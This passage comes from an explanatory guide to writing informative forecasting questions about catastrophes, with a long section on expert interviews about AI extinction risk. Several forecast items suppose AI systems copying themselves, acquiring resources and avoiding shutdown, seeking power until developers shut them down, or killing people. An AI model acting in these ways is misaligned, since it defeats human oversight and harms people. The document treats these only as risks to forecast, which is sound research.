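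In a second case, the event was more probable but the question scored much lower. In 2023, forecasters who disagreed about AI risk considered whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would conclude by 2030 that the best models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, discussed the answers with Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, and a Yes would have raised their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. Karger explained that the question had a low value of information for them because they thought a Yes was so unlikely.

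Rarity only partly explains the METR question's low score. With Karger's round figures, the question is worth 0.0002 bits to the sceptics, about a fourteenth of what the other forecaster would get from an event half as likely. A Yes on the METR question is weaker evidence than that event, and it would come in only 10% of the futures that end in catastrophe. The score is not low by every standard, since it is 1.8% of the maximum, close to the 1.7% average for the revenue question that ranked second among the 2030 questions in the survey.

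The survey also has examples of rare and common questions doing well on different measures. Three questions resolving between 2050 and 2070 stand out:

| Question | Group | Average P(C) | Average relative risk | Percentage of maximum | Pairwise wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people | Generalists | 6% | 23 | 6.3% | 67% |
| Developers shut down a power-seeking AI | Generalists | 38% | 2.4 | 1.6% | 87% |
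| No aligned AGI by 2070 | Experts | 46% | 1.5 | 14.7% | 95% |

The million deaths must be unintended, and a panel must later judge that the world's response has not noticeably reduced the risk of a repeat. The last question resolves Yes if no AI system has both broad human-like abilities and good evidence that it pursues the goals its developers intended. "Pairwise wins" measures robustness by counting how often each question beat the others in its group when the researchers repeatedly resampled their respondents.

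For the generalists, the rare question had the higher average score, but the common one won more reliably. For the experts, a common question with a modest effect did better on both measures. None of the differences in average score was statistically significant, and each average comes from only six to eight people, so this is weak evidence about AI. It does show that either type of question can score higher when real forecasters supply the numbers.

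Because of the limit on P(U|C), an event with a 6% chance can multiply the risk by at most 17, so nobody could consistently hold both of the rare question's averages, a 6% chance and a multiplier of 23. The average of 23 is possible only because it combines different people's answers, including one very strong opinion. The question about bank accounts and elections depends just as heavily on one person. Without the forecaster who scored it at 25% of the maximum, its average would fall from 3.55% to about 0.5%.

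### What silence shows

Most rare decisive events have no scheduled date. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) distinguishes events that arrive on schedule, such as next quarter's growth figures, from events that can happen at any time, such as earthquakes. News of an earthquake comes all at once, but evidence that one isn't coming builds up slowly, with each day that passes without one. This evidence is easy to ignore, even when it becomes strong.

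Suppose we ask the rare decisive question afresh every year. The event has a 9% chance each year if the catastrophe is coming and a 0.11% chance if it isn't, which averages to the original 1%. The likelihood ratio of a quiet year is 0.91/0.9989, or 0.911. For ten quiet years in a row:

likelihood ratio = 0.911^10 = 0.394

odds of U = 1/9 × 0.394 = 0.0438

P(U) = 0.0438 / 1.0438 = 4.2%

One quiet year lowers the estimate from 10% to 9.2%, and ten lower it by more than half. A forecaster who still says 10% after ten quiet years should have other evidence pointing towards catastrophe. But the quiet years don't mean she is safe, since 39% of the futures that end in catastrophe would also begin with ten quiet years.

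Forecasters can also ask a single question about whether the event will happen at least once in the whole decade. The chance of a Yes is 7.1%, and a Yes would raise P(U) to 86%. The expected information is 0.19 bits, which is 41% of the maximum and more than twice the score of the required step. A question that looks poor over one year can therefore be excellent over ten, if people are willing to wait that long.

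This assumes that the years are independent given U, meaning that once we know whether the catastrophe is coming, a quiet year doesn't change the chance of the event next year. The calculation also leaves out the evidence from the catastrophe not happening in those ten years.

Independence fails if some routes to the catastrophe give no warning. Suppose half of the catastrophic futures have an 18% chance of the event each year, and the other half have none. The average in the first year is still 9%, so the question looks the same at the start. But after ten years without the event, P(U) has fallen only to 6.0%. Those years have mostly ruled out the catastrophes that give warning, and more years without the event cannot take P(U) below 5%.

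It also fails if the event isn't possible yet. If the necessary technology arrives only after seven years, the first seven quiet years are no evidence, and the last three lower P(U) only to 7.7%. This is a serious problem for questions about AI, because a quiet year with weak models is little evidence about stronger ones. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the participants who were more concerned about AI would take some comfort from a No to the METR question, because years of progress would have passed without the dangerous abilities becoming apparent. How much comfort they should take depends on how far the models advanced in those years.

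Silence is also weaker evidence when the event could happen without anyone reporting it. If half of these events stayed secret, ten years without a report would lower P(U) from 10% to 6.6% instead of 4.2%.

### Smoking guns and hoops

Political scientists named these patterns of evidence long before forecasters began scoring questions in bits. Process tracing is a method for working out what caused an event, such as a war or a change of policy, from evidence within that case. Stephen Van Evera, an international relations scholar, named several of its tests in 1997.

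A hoop test checks for something that must be there if an explanation is right. BetterEvaluation, a website about evaluation methods, gives the example of timing, since a cause has to come before its effect. Failing the test rules an explanation out, but passing doesn't confirm it. A smoking-gun test looks for evidence that would be very hard to explain any other way. In an article in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research, Spring 2014*, Andrew Bennett writes that a hypothesis must pass its hoop tests to survive, while passing a smoking-gun test is enough to affirm it. A third kind, the straw-in-the-wind test, gives weak support without settling the question.

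Three of our four questions match these tests closely:

| Test | Nearest question | Chance of a Yes if U is coming | Chance of a Yes if it isn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking gun | Rare decisive | 9% | 0.11% |
| Hoop | Required step | 98% | 50% |
| Straw in the wind | Common weak | 55% | 49% |

The middling question (50% and 16.7%) falls between them. The matches are imperfect, because a Yes to the rare decisive question leaves a 10% chance that no catastrophe is coming, and a No to the required step leaves a 0.44% chance that one is.

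Later work replaced the all-or-nothing tests with probabilities. Fairfield and Charman's *Formal Bayesian process tracing* describes a move from informal analogies with Bayesian reasoning to actual Bayesian calculation. *A set-theoretic approach to Bayesian process tracing* treats the tests as zones in a continuous space, so evidence can be more or less like a smoking gun. It also assesses evidence by how consequential and how expected it is, which is close to the trade-off between force and probability discussed here. Bennett, in *Process tracing for program evaluation*, considers explicit Bayesian calculation promising but says nobody has yet proved that it improves people's conclusions.

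When a catastrophe is improbable, a hoop test can give a conclusive answer more often than a smoking gun can. If P(U) is 10%, an answer that makes the catastrophe certain can have a probability of at most 10%, but an answer that rules it out can have a probability as high as 90%. A No to the required step has a divergence of only 0.125 bits, about a twentieth of that for a Yes to the rare decisive question, but the No has a probability of 45% and the Yes only 1%. The No alone therefore contributes 0.057 bits to the score, more than twice the rare decisive question's total.

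A question writer who looks only for warning signs will miss these questions, because the answer that matters is the uneventful one. Experts asked for indicators tend to propose dramatic events, so the writer may need to ask them directly what must happen before a catastrophe can occur.

Whether a question is a smoking gun or a hoop also depends on who is answering, because people can assign different likelihoods to the answers to the same question. A Yes to the METR question would have surprised the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration and raised their estimate tenfold, so for them the question was something like a smoking gun. It was closer to a hoop for the concerned group, because a No would have reassured them.

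### The case for keeping rare questions

Expected information measures how much a forecaster expects to learn, which can be a poor guide to how much good a warning would do. If a drastic precaution would certainly prevent the catastrophe but cost 30% as much as the catastrophe, it is worth taking only when P(U) is above 30%, and only the rare decisive event could raise P(U) that high. The expected gain from watching for that event is 1% × (90% − 30%), or 0.6% of the harm the catastrophe would do. If that harm is a trillion dollars, the gain is six billion dollars, for a question that might take a few hours of work a year.

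Watching for a rare event takes little effort. Forecasters state P(C) and P(U|C) once, and afterwards someone only needs to notice whether the event has happened. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests looking for "red and green flags", events that would change one side's view a great deal even if they are very unlikely.

Just thinking of the event may also be useful. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022), which is mainly about training AI models to forecast, argues that noticing a neglected danger is orders of magnitude more valuable than refining a known probability by a few percentage points. The paper offers no measurement to support this claim, which it makes to criticise forecasting competitions for refining estimates of dangers people already know about. Still, the claim gives question writers some reason to write down a strange possibility before they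 know how it will score.

A rare question is worth including as an early warning only if someone could still act on a Yes. The same paper cites the view that societies must deal with existential risks while they are still small and easy to stop, and that waiting for all the evidence often means waiting too long. The survey's question about a million deaths shows the difficulty, because it could resolve Yes only after AI systems had killed a million people and a panel had judged the world's response inadequate.

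### The case for dropping them

The main objection is that nobody can tell whether forecasts of rare events are any good. If the event doesn't happen, a forecaster who said 1% gets a Brier score of 0.0001 and one who said 0.1% gets 0.000001, a difference far too small to learn from. Asking many such questions helps less than one might hope. If 100 independent events each have a 1% chance, there is still a 37% chance that none happens.

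*Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* notes that the evidence for forecasters' usefulness comes from events with probabilities between roughly 5% and 95%. Karger says of extinction forecasts that researchers do not yet know how to elicit very low probabilities. Assessing a rare indicator of a rare catastrophe requires two such probabilities, P(U) and P(C).

This matters because the score changes almost in proportion to P(C). If the rare decisive event has a 0.1% chance instead of 1%, the question is worth 0.0025 bits, about a tenth of the original 0.026, which puts it close to the bottom of the list. If the event has a 10% chance, the question is worth 0.34 bits, thirteen times the original and far more than any of the other three. For the middling question, a forecaster who is unsure whether P(C) is 15% or 25% gets scores from 0.025 to 0.051 bits, which is enough of a difference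 to matter but only a factor of two.

The score is also hard to check afterwards. Dai and colleagues point out that only one of a question's two answers happens, so nobody observes how far the other would have moved beliefs. The rare decisive question resolves No 99 times out of 100. A No has a divergence of 0.0005 bits, about a fiftieth of the question's expected information, so even an excellent rare question will usually look uninformative after it resolves.

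If the event does happen, people draw the opposite conclusion. *Time preference effects in forecasting* describes the Forecaster's Dilemma, in which forecasts get exceptional attention only after an extreme event such as the 2008 financial crisis or the COVID-19 pandemic. Someone who predicts disaster every year will look wise the year one comes, because nobody counts the other predictions.

A Yes/No question about an extreme event can also hide how bad the event might be. A question about whether more than a million people will die has the same answer whether the toll is just over a million or a billion. A low forecast can also encourage people to act as if there were no risk. This danger grows with every quiet year, because a forecaster who wrongly assumes independence will be reassured more than the evidence justifies.

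### A place for both

These arguments are mostly about different uses of a question. The objections are strong reasons not to spend forecasters' time on rare events, or to use such events to judge who forecasts well. They are much weaker against keeping a short list of events to watch for, with an agreed response if one happens. Whoever watches the list needs P(U|C) to be roughly right, but can recognise a Yes without knowing whether P(C) is 1% or 0.1%.

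For everything else, a reasonable precaution is to divide P(C) by ten and check whether the question is still worth asking. The rare decisive question would still beat the common weak one by a factor of three, but it would fall much further behind the middling one. The forecaster's 0.5% event, which scored 25% of the maximum, would score 2.3%. Its probability could not be multiplied by ten, because with P(U) at 0.1% and P(U|C) at 10%, P(C) cannot exceed 1%. At 1%, every future that ends in extinction already includes the event.

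A minimum probability is simpler to apply but more likely to exclude good questions. McCaslin and colleagues asked their interviewees for events with at least a 10% chance, sometimes given that an earlier event in the same chain had happened. They later wondered whether the minimum should be higher, partly because more likely events might include more of the valuable questions. But the generalists gave their highest-scoring question only a 6% chance, so a strict 10% minimum would have excluded it. It would be better to estimate the share of catastrophic futures in which the event would happen, and to be suspicious of any rare event for which that share is small.

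## How to find candidate questions

A question writer can find candidates by breaking the issue into parts, by imagining several ways it could develop, or by interviewing experts. It makes sense to work in that order, because the first two methods take little effort and show her what to ask the experts.

### Drivers and signals

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* (2022) describes a top-down way to break an issue into forecasting questions. The question writer starts with a *strategic issue*, which is usually too broad to forecast directly. She lists the *drivers* that influence it and splits the larger ones into sub-drivers. For each of these she looks for *signals*, which are specific measurements or events that show how a driver is changing, and turns them into forecasting questions. The initiative, which runs a public forecasting site, took the method from Cultivate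 Labs, a company that built on techniques American intelligence analysts use.

For the earlier question of whether climate change will kill or displace more than two billion people by 2100, the drivers might be emissions, the climate's sensitivity to them, and people's ability to adapt. Coal use is a sub-driver of emissions, and one signal would be whether the world burns more coal in 2030 than in 2025. Laying the issue out like this helps a writer notice gaps, such as having ten questions about emissions and none about adaptation.

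Once forecasts come in, the initiative recombines them into a dashboard, report or index, a step it calls recomposition. Managers, analysts and subject experts judge how the forecasts interact. But a diagram of drivers and signals contains no probabilities, so the writer can't use it to work out which signal is most informative. Coal use might predict emissions very well and still be weak evidence about the two billion people.

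### Scenarios and question clusters

Governments and companies often prepare for the future by writing several scenarios and planning for each. Scenarios cover many possibilities, but planners who try to prepare for all of them may find it too hard to act. A single forecasting question, on the other hand, may give too narrow a view, as the slides *TR 2021 Strategic Foresight* (Treasurers Roundtable, 2021) point out. *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2021) proposes combining the two. Planners first write the scenarios, then develop a *question cluster*, a group of nearer-term questions whose answers give an early indication of which scenario is unfolding.

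To build a cluster, the writer looks for events that are likely in one scenario and unlikely in the others. Here is an invented example for the climate question:

| Scenario | Chance of the scenario | P(U) in that scenario | Chance that coal use rises by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid cuts in emissions | 50% | 4% | 5% |
| Slow cuts | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Rising emissions | 20% | 25% | 60% |

The average of P(U) over the three scenarios is 10%. The chance that coal use rises is 0.50 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 20.5%. If it does rise, P(U) goes only from 10% to 18.0%, even though the probability of the third scenario goes from 20% to 0.12/0.205 = 58.5%. If coal use doesn't rise, P(U) falls to 7.9%. The question scores 2.5% of the maximum.

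Adding more questions to the cluster would raise its value to at most 0.045 bits, or 9.6% of the maximum, which is the value of knowing for certain which scenario is unfolding. This limit applies if the questions are evidence about U only because they are evidence about the scenario. A writer should therefore choose scenarios that differ widely in P(U). If P(U) were 10% in all three, even a cluster that identified the right scenario with certainty would provide no evidence about the catastrophe.

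This arithmetic also works only if the scenarios are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility. Planners tend to write three or four vivid scenarios, so it is safer to add a "none of these" scenario and estimate P(U) for it too.

### Conditional trees

McCaslin and colleagues tested a way to get both the events and the numbers from experts. Between May 2022 and October 2023, they interviewed 24 people about the risk that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Twenty-one were experts, most of them specialists in AI risk, and three were superforecasters, generalists with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

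In each interview they drew a *conditional tree*, a diagram that starts from today's P(U), branches on whether an indicator event happens, and shows the new P(U) at the end of each branch. It is a simple Bayesian network, a map of how events change each other's probabilities. Interviewees could learn what they needed in about ten minutes.

The interview was supposed to take an hour:

1. In the first 5 minutes, the interviewer explained the tree and the aims.
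2. Over the next 5 to 10 minutes, she asked for P(U), without probing the reasons, and for the main forces driving the risk.
3. The interviewee then spent 15 to 20 minutes on an event that could happen by an early date, usually 2030.
4. Two later events, usually for 2050 and 2070, took 10 to 15 minutes each.
5. The last 5 minutes went on closing questions, such as whom the interviewee disagreed with but respected.

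For each event, the interviewee brainstormed possibilities that would raise P(U) a lot. The interviewer read the list back and asked for the best one, or the best combination. The interviewee added detail and then gave P(U|C). If the interviewee began with a very high P(U), the interviewer could ask for events that would lower it instead.

The researchers promised $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions. They did not ask the experts to write resolution rules, because few had practice at it and it would have used up the hour. A separate team turned the interview notes into 75 questions but left some unfinished.

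### The 10% rule

Interviewees had to name events they considered at least 10% likely. This kept them from spending the hour on events that almost nobody expects, and meant that no event could multiply an interviewee's P(U) by more than ten. In practice, the average event multiplied it by 1.89, and the middle half of the multipliers lay between 1.3 and 2.

The rule is looser than it sounds, because an interviewee could apply it assuming that the previous event in the tree had happened. If three events in a row each have a 10% chance given the one before, the chance that all three happen is 0.1%. The researchers later presented the questions individually, so an event that only makes sense as the third step may look very improbable.

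McCaslin and colleagues note that experts sometimes give dangerous events in their own field higher probabilities than generalists do. For example, the experts who later rated the question about AI shutting people out of bank accounts, elections, travel or the internet gave it a 37% chance on average, while the generalists gave it 16%. A writer who wants events that generalists will consider 10% likely may therefore have to ask experts for events they consider more likely than that.

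The researchers considered a higher minimum partly because interviewees might fix on the number 10%. A higher minimum could also lead to more informative questions. With P(U) at 10%, an event that multiplies the risk by 1.89 scores 1.3% of the maximum if it has a 10% chance of happening, and 9.0% if it has a 40% chance. The score is about seven times as high because a No lowers P(U) to 4.1% instead of 9.0%. Events that are this likely and raise the risk this much are harder to find, and experts may not look for them if the interviewer has just mentioned 10%.

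### From 75 questions to 13

Rating a question carefully takes about 20 minutes, so rating all 75 would have taken each forecaster 25 hours. The researchers instead asked eight generalists for quick forecasts of P(C) and P(U|C), at about one minute per question. Five of the researchers' teammates and collaborators who knew the views of worried experts well also ranked the questions on those experts' behalf.

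The researchers selected the top questions from each group and some on which the groups disagreed. To check the screening, they also included two random questions from those that both groups had ranked in the bottom half. They then restored two questions they had screened out, which left 13 from the interviews. The same eight generalists spent about 20 minutes rating each question, although one generalist did not rate them all. Eleven experts also took part, but each answered only three or six questions, so every question they rated has answers from only four to six experts.

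For comparison, the generalists rated ten questions about AI from two forecasting websites, Metaculus and Manifold Markets. The researchers chose these mainly by how many people had forecast or traded on them.

### Results

Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten website questions. The other four came 12th, 13th, 14th and 20th out of 23. These are the generalists' five highest-scoring questions and the two best from the websites:

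| Question | Source | Resolves by | Percentage of maximum | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people and the response is inadequate | Interviews | 2050 | 6.34% | 23.2 |
| AI shuts many people out of banks, elections, travel or the internet | Interviews | 2030 | 3.55% | 13.4 |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | Interviews | 2030 | 1.68% | 2.5 |
| Developers shut down a power-seeking AI | Interviews | 2050 | 1.59% | 2.4 |
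| Experts consider an extinction-level pathogen feasible | Interviews | 2030 | 1.37% | 1.9 |
| OpenAI says it has solved the core problems of aligning superintelligence | Website | 2027 | 0.28% | Not reported |
| An AI passes a long Turing test | Website | 2030 | 0.27% | 1.1 |

The question about shutting people out would resolve Yes if, for example, AI systems in some country cut at least 1% of the population off from all or much of their money for a year, or stopped at least 5% of adult citizens from voting in a national election. For the pathogen question, a panel judges whether someone could build such a pathogen within 70 years, and whether it could cost less than five million dollars. This question scored well even though a Yes requires no attack or deaths. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that questions like this may benefit from leaving out how people would use the technology, which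 is uncertain and divisive.

Several of the popular website questions provided almost no evidence about extinction. The questions of whether a language model will beat a top chess grandmaster and whether an AI will generate a high-quality film both scored 0.00% after rounding. The Turing test question failed because a Yes would hardly have changed the generalists' estimate of the risk, not because the event was unlikely. They gave it a 43% chance.

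Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the websites (p = .025). Among questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, they were on average eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10).

The interviews also turned up different subjects. The researchers sorted the 75 interview questions and 265 website questions by topic, counting some under more than one. Harm from AI made up 20% of the interview classifications and 7% of the website ones. For alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intended, the figures were 20% and 12%. One researcher then compared 31 of the experts' ideas about alignment with the existing questions and judged that the websites had wholly or mostly covered only two. This is one team member's judgement, but it suggests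 that interviews can fill gaps that a popular website leaves.

An interviewer should ask which way each event would move P(U), even when the answer seems obvious. In a summary that the Forecasting Research Institute published on a web forum, the experts thought extinction more likely if AI shut many people out of institutions. This puzzled a reader, who pointed out that such a shock might also frighten governments into acting. The institute replied that few experts had answered, and that this type of warning might not provoke a useful response. In its earlier project with people who disagreed about AI, a Yes to a question about warnings that involved large numbers of deaths or great damage would instead have lowered the worried group's estimate.

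### How far to trust the ninefold gap

Eight generalists are a very small sample, and the averages for their top two questions each depend heavily on one respondent. The results also depend on one interviewee. McCaslin and colleagues' question labels show that the generalists' top two both came from the same interview, as did the experts' favourite, which asks whether there will still be no aligned AI with broad human-like abilities by 2070. That interview took one of the 24 hours of interviewing, so another team with a dozen interviews could easily miss the person who supplies its best ideas.

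Removing all three of these questions is a severe test, because it also removes the two averages that depend most on single respondents. Based on the published averages, the remaining interview questions still score about seven times as high as the website questions for 2030 and about five times as high for 2050–2070. With every question included, the same calculation gives about ten and twelve times, slightly more than the published ratios.

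A more serious weakness of the comparison is that the interview questions had mostly passed a screen for informativeness, while the website questions were selected for popularity. People choose website questions because they are fun or important in themselves, and McCaslin and colleagues say it is unsurprising that a deliberate search for informative questions did better. The study therefore can't separate the effect of the interviews from the effect of the screening.

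The two questions picked at random from the bottom half give a rough idea of what interviews produce without screening. They averaged 0.14% of the maximum, compared with 0.12% for the ten website questions. This is weak evidence, because there were only two questions and they came from the worse half of the list. Still, a writer who can't afford interviews should probably start by screening a few hundred existing questions, which nobody in this study tried.

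Website questions did better in the experts' ratings, though the experts rated only two of them. One, on the Turing test, came last among their 2030 questions. The other, on whether a machine will match human intelligence before 2040, scored 4.19%, ahead of three of the five interview questions they rated for the later period. The same question scored 0.14% in the generalists' ratings. The ninefold gap applies to people who start out thinking extinction from AI is very unlikely, and nobody has measured it for people who are worried.

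### The screen's mistakes

The screen may have discarded better questions than it kept if quick ratings are a poor guide to careful ones. For the 2030 questions, the correlation between the generalists' quick and later scores was only 0.03. Every respondent scored the deep-learning revenue question zero in the quick round, but it ranked second two months later. The pathogen question fell from 7.84% to 1.37%, though its wording had also changed.

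The correlation for the later questions was 0.99, but a single extreme value can produce a correlation that high almost alone, and the question about a million deaths had an extreme score from one respondent in both rounds. For most of the other later questions, the correlations were between 0.1 and 0.4.

The experts' stand-ins did no better on the near-term questions. Their scores for 2030 were negatively correlated with the experts' scores, so the experts tended to prefer questions that the stand-ins had ranked low. One question picked at random from the bottom half was about AI systems buying goods and services on their own. The experts ranked it second, and the generalists ranked it last.

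The screen removed two questions that the researchers later restored, including the one about a million deaths. The screen ranked questions by the median of the generalists' answers, while the final results use the mean. A single very high answer can raise the mean a lot without affecting the median, which probably explains why the question failed the screen but ranked first in the final results.

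A quick screen should remove only questions that nobody finds informative. Each rater spends 20 minutes on a bad question that gets through, but a good question dropped at this stage is usually lost. Passing a few discarded questions to the careful round, as the researchers did, would also help, because otherwise nobody would find out if the screen was removing good ones.

### What the interviewers would change

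Interviewees tended to propose dramatic, improbable events over likelier, less exciting ones. McCaslin and colleagues suspect they encouraged this by asking what would raise P(U) most, which brings disasters to mind. Their suggested script still asks for the event that would most increase or decrease the probability of the outcome, with the same 10% minimum, but it also asks for P(C). The interviewer can then calculate rough scores for several ideas on the spot and show the interviewee that a less dramatic event may score higher.

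The original interviews usually followed a path of increasing risk, so they would often have missed required steps. The script could ask for those steps directly.

The fixed dates of 2030, 2050 and 2070 also caused problems, because some experts expected the important developments in AI well before 2050 and so had little to say. The interviewers began letting people propose their own dates. They expect that starting with the latest date and working backwards would produce quite different answers.

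Interviews often ran out of time. The planned stages take 50 to 70 minutes in total, so an interview could overrun even if it went to plan. Dropping the third event would save 10 to 15 minutes. McCaslin and colleagues expect that future studies would usually do better to write only one or two questions per interview, since most of the work was writing and rating questions afterwards. They found experts willing to be interviewed but much less willing to rate questions.

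Some of their other advice would suit almost any interview:

- Show people the tree as it grows.
- Leave silences for the interviewee to fill.
- Avoid suggesting answers.
- Complete the notes within an hour of finishing, because whoever writes the question later will need to know what the expert meant.

The choice of interviewees also shapes the list. The researchers wanted a mix of views on how soon advanced AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. But they found people through recommendations, and 13 of the 21 experts put the risk of extinction above 10%, while only one put it below 1%. They added the three generalists partly to correct this. In 15 of the expert interviews, people named signs of trouble with alignment as the best warnings, but the generalists who rated the questions found most of that material uninformative. A writer who wants the final questions to inform both sides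 of a dispute needs to interview people from each side.

### Cheaper and larger versions

Conditional trees are expensive, so McCaslin and colleagues suggest using AI models or paid crowds to generate and filter questions. Dai and colleagues have since tested AI models as question writers. A writer could also have a model or a crowd fill in the drivers and signals, then use a few short interviews to find what is missing.

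A larger group of forecasters would help settle whether the highest-scoring questions are as informative as their scores suggest. In August 2024, McCaslin and colleagues opened a public series on Metaculus with the extinction question, four of the most informative indicators, and conditional questions linking each indicator to extinction, hoping to compare the public's forecasts with those in the study. They have also tried conditional trees on baseball games, which finish within hours, and they recommend repeating the method on subjects such as nuclear policy and climate change. Researchers could check whether the questions that scored well in advance helped predict the outcome if they chose a subject where the ultimate question resolves within a few years.

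## How to set the event, threshold and deadline

Interviews and diagrams of drivers produce ideas for questions, such as "major progress in understanding how AI models work". A forecaster then has to turn each idea into a question with a definite answer, and the wording partly determines how informative the question is. Dai and colleagues compared questions that different AI models wrote about the same outcome. Among pairs with very similar wording in which both questions included a number, the numbers differed in 84% of pairs and the questions resolved differently in 24%.

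McCaslin and colleagues had their question writers draft several versions of a question for each expert's idea before choosing one. The writers considered how much of the idea each version captured, how easy it would be to resolve, and how much effort it would take to forecast. They also checked whether a version could resolve Yes when the expert's concern had not come true, or No when it had.

### Choosing the event

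Two cases from Dai and colleagues show how much the choice of event can matter. They scored each indicator question by how far a prediction market on the ultimate question moved when it resolved.

After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre in October 2025, eight AI models wrote indicator questions for whether any of them would be recovered by 31 December. Five of the questions could resolve Yes on an arrest alone. On 25 October the French authorities announced two arrests, and the market's probability of a recovery rose from about 24% to 43%, a divergence of 0.135 bits. Another model's question required a suspect to be arrested and charged. The charges came four days later, after traders had reacted to the arrests, and that question scored 0.002 bits.

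Someone who had heard nothing since the theft would have learned about as much from the charges as from the arrests, so the stricter question was not necessarily weaker evidence. It scored badly because, by the time its answer came, people already knew most of what it could tell them. A question meant as an early warning should therefore resolve on the first reliable public sign, while one that people will consult only years later can wait for formal confirmation.

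The second case concerns NewJeans, a South Korean pop group in a contract dispute with its label, ADOR. The ultimate question was whether the group would perform again in 2025. On 12 November, news broke that the group would return, and the market moved sharply. Four questions, including one about formal talks on restarting group activities, resolved on that news and scored 0.502 bits each. A question about concert dates or tour plans and another about a live performance did not resolve on the news, because neither event happened by the end of November, and scored 0.0007 bits.

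One of the four successful questions asked whether the group or its members would make a public statement about their plans for 2025. A statement that they were never coming back would also have counted, so a Yes could have raised or lowered P(U). The question scored well because the statement happened to be good news. As Dai and colleagues caution, the score for a single answer is not the question's expected information. A question writer should check that every event that counts as a Yes would move P(U) in the same direction.

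When a development is too hard to define, the question writer needs a narrower event to stand for it. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) suggests replacing "Will China and Taiwan go to war?" with a question about whether either side will fire more than ten missiles at the other within 24 hours, because "missile" is much easier to define than "war". But a war could begin with a blockade, and a brief exchange of missiles could end without a war. When estimating P(U|C), the forecaster therefore has to consider the missile event itself, including cases where no war follows.

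### Choosing the threshold

Moving a threshold changes the probability of a Yes and its strength in opposite directions. Take the earlier question of whether climate change will kill or displace more than two billion people by 2100, with P(U) at 10%. Suppose that the average global temperature in 2040 will be about 2.0°C above its pre-industrial level if U is coming and about 1.8°C if it isn't. In both cases the temperature follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2°C. These figures are invented. They give the following results:

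| Resolves Yes above | P(C) | P(U) after Yes | P(U) after No | Percentage of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6°C | 85% | 11.4% | 1.6% | 2.9% |
| 1.8°C | 53% | 15.8% | 3.4% | 7.1% |
| 2.0°C | 19% | 25.9% | 6.2% | 8.4% |
| 2.2°C | 3.6% | 43.7% | 8.7% | 4.5% |
| 2.4°C | 0.35% | 65.2% | 9.8% | 1.0% |

The most alarming threshold has the lowest score, about a ninth of the best. The threshold with the most uncertain answer, 1.8°C, scores well but not best. In this example, setting the threshold 0.2°C too low is safer than setting it 0.2°C too high.

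To set a sensible threshold, the question writer needs to know the current value and how fast it usually changes. McCaslin and colleagues' question writers adjusted thresholds, or dropped parts of a question, when a Yes or a No looked too probable. If nobody knows roughly where the threshold should go, it is reasonable to ask two questions with different thresholds. This also preserves more of the evidence, because a single threshold of 2°C, for example, gives the same answer for 2.01°C and 2.6°C.

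### Choosing the deadline

A deadline works like a threshold on time. Extending it from one year to ten made the rare decisive question much more informative, but a long deadline can make a question less informative if the event will probably happen eventually.

A shorter deadline can make a question about an AI benchmark, a standard test of what AI systems can do, more informative. Suppose the question is whether any system will score 80% on a difficult mathematics test within five years, and the chance is 95% if a catastrophe is coming and 85% if it isn't. A Yes raises P(U) from 10% to only 11.0%, and the question scores 1.4% of the maximum. Now suppose the chance of reaching 80% within the first year is 30% if the catastrophe is coming and 10% if it isn't. A one-year question would then score 4.1% of the maximum, and a Yes would raise P(U) to 25%.

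A question with a five-year deadline resolves Yes whether a system passes the threshold after eight months or after four years and eight months. The resolution doesn't record how early the system passed, which is the informative part. The question writer can keep that information by asking about several deadlines or by asking for the date.

Once a system has passed a threshold, asking about that threshold again is uninformative because the answer is already known. A harder threshold on the same test may not help for long either. In their instructions to AI question writers, Dai and colleagues warn about comparing two models on a benchmark that becomes *saturated*, meaning that both score 100%. Such a question can still be resolved, but its answer no longer shows which model is better. If a system passed because the test questions were in its training data, the forecasting question would resolve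 correctly, but the result would be poor evidence about the ability that made the threshold seem important.

When deadlines are short, many questions may resolve No simply because the event hasn't happened yet. This was true of 64% of the questions in Dai and colleagues' study, where questions had to resolve within 30 days. Bosse and colleagues noticed that questions about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolved No, which mostly reflects how slowly institutions move.

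The source also has to publish its figures before the question closes. A statistic for December may not appear until February, so the rules should set one deadline for the event and another for checking whether it happened. The writer also has to decide in advance whether a postponement, such as a government delaying a safety test until after the deadline, counts as a No or cancels the question.

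### Joining conditions with AND or OR

A question writer with two signs of the same risk can require both, accept either, or ask about each separately. Suppose signs A and B are independent given U, and each has the middling question's likelihoods (50% if U is coming, 16.7% if it isn't).

| Question | P(C) | P(U) after Yes | P(U) after No | Percentage of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 20% | 25% | 6.25% | 7.9% |
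| A and B | 5% | 50% | 7.9% | 8.6% |
| A or B | 35% | 21.4% | 3.8% | 11.5% |

Requiring both signs, as the AND question does, reduces false alarms. Only 2.8% of the futures without a catastrophe produce a Yes, compared with 16.7% for A alone. But the AND question also misses three quarters of the catastrophes. The OR question, which requires only one of the signs, misses one quarter. A Yes to the OR question is weaker evidence of a catastrophe, and most of the question's advantage comes from how much a No lowers the probability of one.

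Asking about A and B separately scores 15.2%, more than either combined question, because the forecaster also learns which signs appeared. No single Yes/No question that combines two conditions can be more informative than knowing both answers. The drawback is the extra work of forecasting a second question and estimating the probability of U for each of the four possible pairs of answers.

OR does better than AND here, but a single bad item can greatly lower an OR list's score. Joining the middling question to the common weak one by OR, again assuming independence, lowers the score from 7.9% to 2.4%. The weak event happens about half the time whatever the long-run outcome, so most Yes answers are now very weak evidence about the risk. The writer should check each item on an OR list and remove any that would often happen without adding to the risk.

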